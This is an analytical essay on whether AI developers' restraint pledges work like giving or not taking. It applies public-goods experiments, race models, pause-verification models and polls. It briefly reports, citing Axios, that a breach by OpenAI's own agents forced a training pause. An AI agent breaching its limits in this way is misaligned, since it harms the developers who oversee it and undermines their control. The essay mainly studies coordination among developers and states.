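The best-known call for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes an extra year or two would be very valuable.

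### The wording compared

| Text | Starting point | Act | Effect stressed | Role of rivals | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Development continues | Delay | Catastrophic risk, including from careless rivals | Delay applies if Anthropic leads clearly or all relevant rivals are careful | Risk reports, some external review |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards in place | Keep safeguards | Severe harm | One unsafe release may loosen requirements | Public notice of changes |
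| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Protocols proposed | Adopt them | Severe harm | Adoption may depend on others | Mostly the company's own reports |
| Amodei's essays | Very fast progress | Slow down | Loss of control, misuse | Evaluators no, most slowing yes | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman's proposal | Human abilities | Limit AI's lead over people | Loss of human control | Laboratories agree jointly | Independent auditors |
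| Manchester Compact | Humans in control | Keep control, disclose risks | Loss of human control | Nations agree jointly | Independent checks |
| White House accord | Development continues | Set up controls | Benefits of pressing ahead | None stated | Audits, board oversight |
| Draft treaty | Training under a fixed cap | Do not exceed it | Human extinction, other catastrophes | Coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking |
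| 2023 open letter | GPT-4 | Stop training | Risks to society and humanity | All key actors included | Public and verifiable, method left open |

Sorting these texts takes as much judgement as Cartwright needed to sort experimental instructions, and another reader could fill in some cells differently. Still, in passages about oversight, the signatories provide something, such as access, audits or disclosures, while in passages about limiting capability they delay, slow down, stop or stay below a threshold.

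The starting points vary much more. A developer that slows from extremely fast to fairly fast progress has made a real concession by Amodei's standard, but could still be far above the draft treaty's limit. Two sides that measure from different starting points can therefore disagree about whether the same slowdown deserves anything in return.

Most of the texts also stress harm. The experiments give conflicting results on whether such wording lowers cooperation, so its effect here is hard to predict.

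### Capability that developers have given up

Two developers took action in late 2026, and neither made its action conditional on what rivals did. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would hold back its next model for at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Landymore reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a delay to the release, and quotes Amodei as saying he is willing to extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

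A company that delays a release can still use the model internally, but one that delays training has no new model to use. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are easy to state in days, but their length doesn't show how much capability the company has given up.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, supplied that kind of figure. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of restraint compared with the model Moonshot could have built, but it is still much better at hacking than the model it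 replaced.

Moonshot made the model's weights public on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Rivals can therefore run hacking tests on the model themselves, which they cannot do with the model Anthropic delayed. They can also train the missing skills back in.

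## Is AI restraint more like giving or like not taking?

Moonshot left cyberattack material out of its training data. This decision can be seen as giving, because the company gave up hacking skills it could have produced with its own chips and engineers, or as not taking, because it avoided adding to a danger that other people would have had to live with. No known experiment has tested which way rivals see such a decision, so the answer has to be inferred by comparing AI restraint with the laboratory games on each dimension of the frame. Other people could weigh that comparison differently.

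### The act, the starting place and the externality

The act of restraint looks more like not taking. A developer that does nothing cooperates, because it trains no new model, whereas a player who does nothing in the Give frame contributes nothing. Gächter and colleagues give limits on carbon dioxide emissions as an example of maintaining a public good. Their 2022 work describes a stable climate as something nature has provided and people can keep only by limiting their emissions. AI fits the same pattern if the existing good is a world in which nobody has a particular dangerous capability. Gächter and colleagues use the climate only as an illustration, though, and don't discuss AI.

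For a company that has scheduled a training run, however, continuing is the default. Stopping takes effort because managers have to find other work for the chips and explain the delay to customers and investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, a breach by OpenAI's own agents forced the company to pause training, which seems like an active step. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

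Where a token starts depends on what it stands for. If it is an hour of computing, it starts in private hands, as in the Give frame, because developers already own their chips. If it is a piece of the safety that everyone currently shares, it starts in the pool, as in the Take frame. If it is a gain in capability, it starts in neither place, because nobody has built it yet. The tokens in Andreoni's experiment also began in neither account.

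What people regard as the status quo may matter more than where the resources physically are. In the theory of revealed altruism, a generous act earns more goodwill if it improves on the status quo than if it preserves it. If rivals think of racing as normal, a pause is better than they expected. The White House accord encourages them to see racing as normal, and Basu describes the day it was signed as one of "accelerating ambition". If rivals instead regard a world without the dangerous capability as the status quo, a pause only preserves it.

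Who pauses could also matter. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would help keep the other companies behind, so they may not see the leader's offer as very generous.

The externality is closer to a harm, because a developer that advances imposes risk on people who had no say. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats a loss of control over superintelligence as a public cost, since it would threaten the developer and its rivals alike. But it is just as accurate to say that restraint gives everyone more time to prepare.

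The act and the externality make restraint look more like not taking, while the starting place could go either way. A developer that delays a model knows what it gave up, but its rivals may mainly notice that no model appeared. If so, the developer will expect more in return than its rivals feel they owe. This is a conjecture, but if true, it would be a serious problem for any pledge that relies on goodwill.

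### Safety research is a contribution

Publishing a safety method is giving on all three dimensions. The developer starts with the method, has to act to share it, and benefits others by doing so. Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" relies partly on such contributions, because other companies can adopt what Anthropic publishes.

Rivals can share research without slowing down. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of collaborators for American researchers, and academic cooperation has continued even though the two governments cooperate little. But most AI safety research comes from American researchers without foreign co-authors.

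Tools for verifying a slowdown are a contribution too, since somebody has to build them. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the American government to help create the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They were asking for the means to slow down, not for anyone to hold back now.

A developer could publish its safety methods, pay for verification tools and still build more capable systems as fast as it can. If a pledge includes both contributions like these and limits on capability, the two should therefore be counted separately. Rivals may also match the contributions more readily than the limits, if the laboratory results hold for AI developers.

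### What each reading predicts

These are the predictions for rivals, assuming that they behave like the players in the experiments:

| | If rivals see restraint as giving | If rivals see it as not taking |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to match | More rivals match, many of them only partly | Fewer match, mainly because the half-hearted ones drop out |
| Response to a developer that goes first | Closer to what the first developer did | Weaker |
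| Reaction to a rival that shows no restraint | They find it very unkind | They find it somewhat less unkind |
| Restraint when nobody else shows any | Rare | A little more common |
| Penalties, where rivals can impose them | Milder | Harsher or more frequent |

The predictions call for some caution, even if companies behave like the students in the experiments. Nearly all of the experiments behind them changed whether people gave or took together with whether the resources started with individuals or the group. AI restraint may mix the two frames, with a developer refraining from using resources it already owns. There is little evidence on whether people would treat this mixture more like the Give frame or the Take frame.

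### Where AI departs from the token games

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the four-player token game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view to dispute it. Economists' and philosophers' models of AI races add several features that the token game lacks, none related to framing.

One thing the token game leaves out is the value of being ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the risk that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for a prize. The token game includes harm to others, but it has no prize for finishing with the most tokens.

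Risk may also depend on a threshold. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development, from zero to a maximum, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

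Two equally advanced firms prefer pacing together to racing together if the effective risk of disaster is above

(1 − g) × (α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race side by side. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing means giving up half of that growth. Pacing is worth it to the firms if racing carries a risk of more than about 5% a year. Each firm might still gain by racing alone, so pacing may be stable only if the risk is higher than that.

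Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low enough, and only pacing is when it is high enough. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a developer that also cared about the rest of the world would have more reason to pace.

In this model, only the leader's capability creates risk. Restraint by the firm behind makes nobody safer until it catches up, whereas in the laboratory pool every player's token does the same amount of good. The firms also don't always match each other: in the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firm behind races until it draws level, while the leader waits with its capability a chosen distance above the level of safety.

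Mistakes are also harder to undo in AI development. The Nottingham players started each round with a fresh set of tokens, so a bad round didn't shrink the next pool. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability never falls, and an AI system that is too advanced for current safety knowledge stays dangerous during a pause.

Restraint is also hard to see. Players in the lab experiments usually learned how much their group had left in the pool, but a developer can keep its best model private. Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay between building and deploying a model makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can gain a bigger lead before its rival responds.

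Roussel and colleagues model two unequal states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how certain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. They describe four situations. The last column below is an inference from their model.

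| Situation | State ahead | State behind | Could a conditional pledge help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Hardly needed |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to | Yes, if each believes the other |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | Only if it changes what the state behind stands to gain |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Only with enforcement |

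Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. Pausing becomes more attractive when losing control would be worse or winning would bring a smaller advantage.

People disagree about the benefit of restraint, and a rival that sees no benefit in a pause won't see it as a favour to return. Players in the token game know that each token in the pool earns the group 1.6 points, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows that some leaders are far from accepting that cooperation would help.

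### People and language models in simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played companies in a two-player race. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and the two split the prize if they tied.

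A player who won or tied could still lose everything if they had chosen Unsafe in any round. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han varied this maximum but did not vary any of the three dimensions of the frame.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. Both players therefore do clearly better by staying Safe in the riskier versions. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, while the rival always stays Safe, can expect about 99 units even with a maximum risk of 90%, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, a jump in earnings that the linear token game doesn't have.

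In the two planned tests, players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence was weaker.

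This looks like matching, but it need not be reciprocity, because a player who follows a rival's Unsafe move may just want to keep up. Past moves also influence each other, so the analysis doesn't show that one player's move caused the next. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas the argument for AI restraint is largely about risk to others.

Language models aren't a substitute for human rivals here. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same kind of race with seven models and two to five players. The models responded differently to opponents and to their position in the race, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some recalled the rules well but kept poor track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Presenting the same game differently could also change what they did, so a model's prediction of how a competitor would respond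 to a pledge may depend on how the question is presented.

### How much matching does restraint need?

The four-player game gives a rough idea. Forgoing one unit costs a player 1 point and returns 0.4. If each of the three rivals responds by forgoing a fraction μ of a unit, the pool grows by 1 + 3μ and the player gets back

0.4 × (1 + 3μ).

This is more than the cost of 1 when μ is above 0.5, so restraint has a net benefit if rivals match more than half of it.

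Voluntary matching in the fixed Nottingham groups fell short of that. Their response to one extra token, spread over the three other players, gives a μ of about 0.37 in the Give frame and 0.19 in the Take frame.

The calculation so far ignores the value of being ahead. A player who forgoes one unit while each rival forgoes μ falls behind all of them by 1 − μ. Let r be the value of each unit of lost ground. Restraint then pays if

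0.4 × (1 + 3μ) is greater than 1 + r × (1 − μ).

| Fraction that rivals match (μ) | Return on a forgone unit | Restraint pays if r is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Never (it breaks even at r = 0) |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | Below 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | Below 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | Below 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | Below 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.60 | Any value |

Between μ = 0.6 and μ = 0.9, the return rises by about a third, but the highest value of r that restraint can survive rises sixteenfold. Loose matching may be enough among developers who don't mind falling slightly behind, but in a race for a decisive advantage, matching has to be almost complete. When matching is complete, nobody falls behind, so r has no effect.

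The number of players matters too. Suppose a forgone unit is still worth 1.6 points to the group, divided equally among its members, and r is zero. Two players need to match only a quarter of each other's restraint, while ten need to match about 58%. On this count, an agreement between two governments is easier to sustain than one among many companies, though two close rivals might value their lead much more.

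This assumes that each unit of restraint does the same amount of good. If risk depends on the most advanced model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, restraint by three rivals does little to reduce it when the fourth is ahead and keeps going. The average μ would look good even though the risk had hardly changed.

### Matching by agreement

A voluntary pledge relies on rivals wanting to match, and the frame can affect how much they want to. A binding agreement sets μ in advance. If inspectors can confirm that everyone complies, and the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain, even a selfish rival will match. Full compliance gives the same payoff in both frames, and even a rival that dislikes or distrusts the others can see that full compliance is a good deal.

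The experiments give this argument some support. In the Nottingham experiment, fines almost eliminated the difference between the two pools, although the estimate was imprecise. In the online experiment, where the quota was not enforced, more players broke it in the taking frame than in the giving frame. Whether an unenforced promise is kept may therefore still depend quite a lot on the frame.

Verification also has limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both gain from pausing together, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The pause can hold as long as the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating doesn't exceed either country's gain from cooperating.

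Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so as the pause goes on, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. Once the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

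| Version of Gan's example | How long the countries can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These dates come from illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts. But Gan uses the model to examine the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, and no single change in the table produces a pause of even three years. Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, which is a good reason to count contributions and restraint separately and then combine them.

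Part of a rival's response may not depend on its goodwill. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the follower slows down too. The 81% follows from Gan's assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how quickly it catches up, and nobody has measured it directly. If it is roughly right, a leader's restraint gains more time than its six-month lead suggests, whether people describe that restraint as giving or as not taking.

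Even a well-enforced agreement needs countries or companies to join. Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation, so each side still has to believe that the other will take part. Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and will need government support. The frame could still influence how eager people are to negotiate, even if it matters less once inspections begin.

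### Would rewording a pledge change anything?

The case for rewording is strongest where racing and pacing are both stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk or Roussel and colleagues' Trust situation. Each side then wants to do roughly what it expects the other to do. Labels and frames changed players' expectations in several of the experiments, so a pledge that sounds like the start of joint action might help rivals settle on pacing. Rewording also takes little effort, and a small change in expectations could make a large difference if the choice is finely balanced.

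A company could also word its pledge to make the sacrifice easier to see. Instead of "We will delay our next model," it could say "We are giving up six weeks of sales and a tenth of this model's hacking ability," so that rivals can see what it had and what it gave up. If people match gifts more readily than omissions, the second wording should work better, though no one has tested this with AI pledges.

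There are good reasons to doubt that it would do much. Most laboratory participants saw only one description of a game they had never played. Rivals in AI see each other's data centres, models and job advertisements, and they read hostile accounts of a pledge alongside the official one. A company can't decide what others regard as the status quo, however it words its pledge. A leading company that calls its slowdown a gift may even annoy the companies it is trying to persuade.

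The size of the effect is another problem. Changing the emphasis from harm to benefit made a large difference in Andreoni's experiment, but Cartwright and Ramalingam detected no difference at Essex. Even if new wording could raise matching from the Take level to the Give level in the fixed Nottingham groups, μ would rise from about 0.19 to 0.37. That would cut the first mover's loss by more than half, but it is still below the 0.5 needed to break even. Any value placed on being ahead raises the break-even point further.

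Opinion polls offer a little evidence on wording outside the laboratory. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Wording may explain some of that range, but the versions also asked about different things, and the lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version, which suggests that voters' basic attitude is fairly robust.

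Voters also seem willing to accept some loss of competitiveness. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten American voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,299 voters surveyed in March 2025 wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, but a majority also wanted America to keep its lead. In the calculation above, this means many voters support restraint and still have an r above zero. None of these pollsters compared giving with not taking, or asked about a promise that depends on what a rival does.

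Changing what a pledge requires would probably achieve more than rewording it. A developer could pledge to move a stated number of chips from training to a safety project that rivals can inspect. The pledge would resemble the Give frame in substance as well as wording, because the developer would start with the chips, would have to act, and would give an amount that others could count. Rivals would also have a number to match. Inspectors would have to make sure that the safety project didn't become another way to build more capable models, and that the developer didn't buy new chips to replace the ones it had moved.
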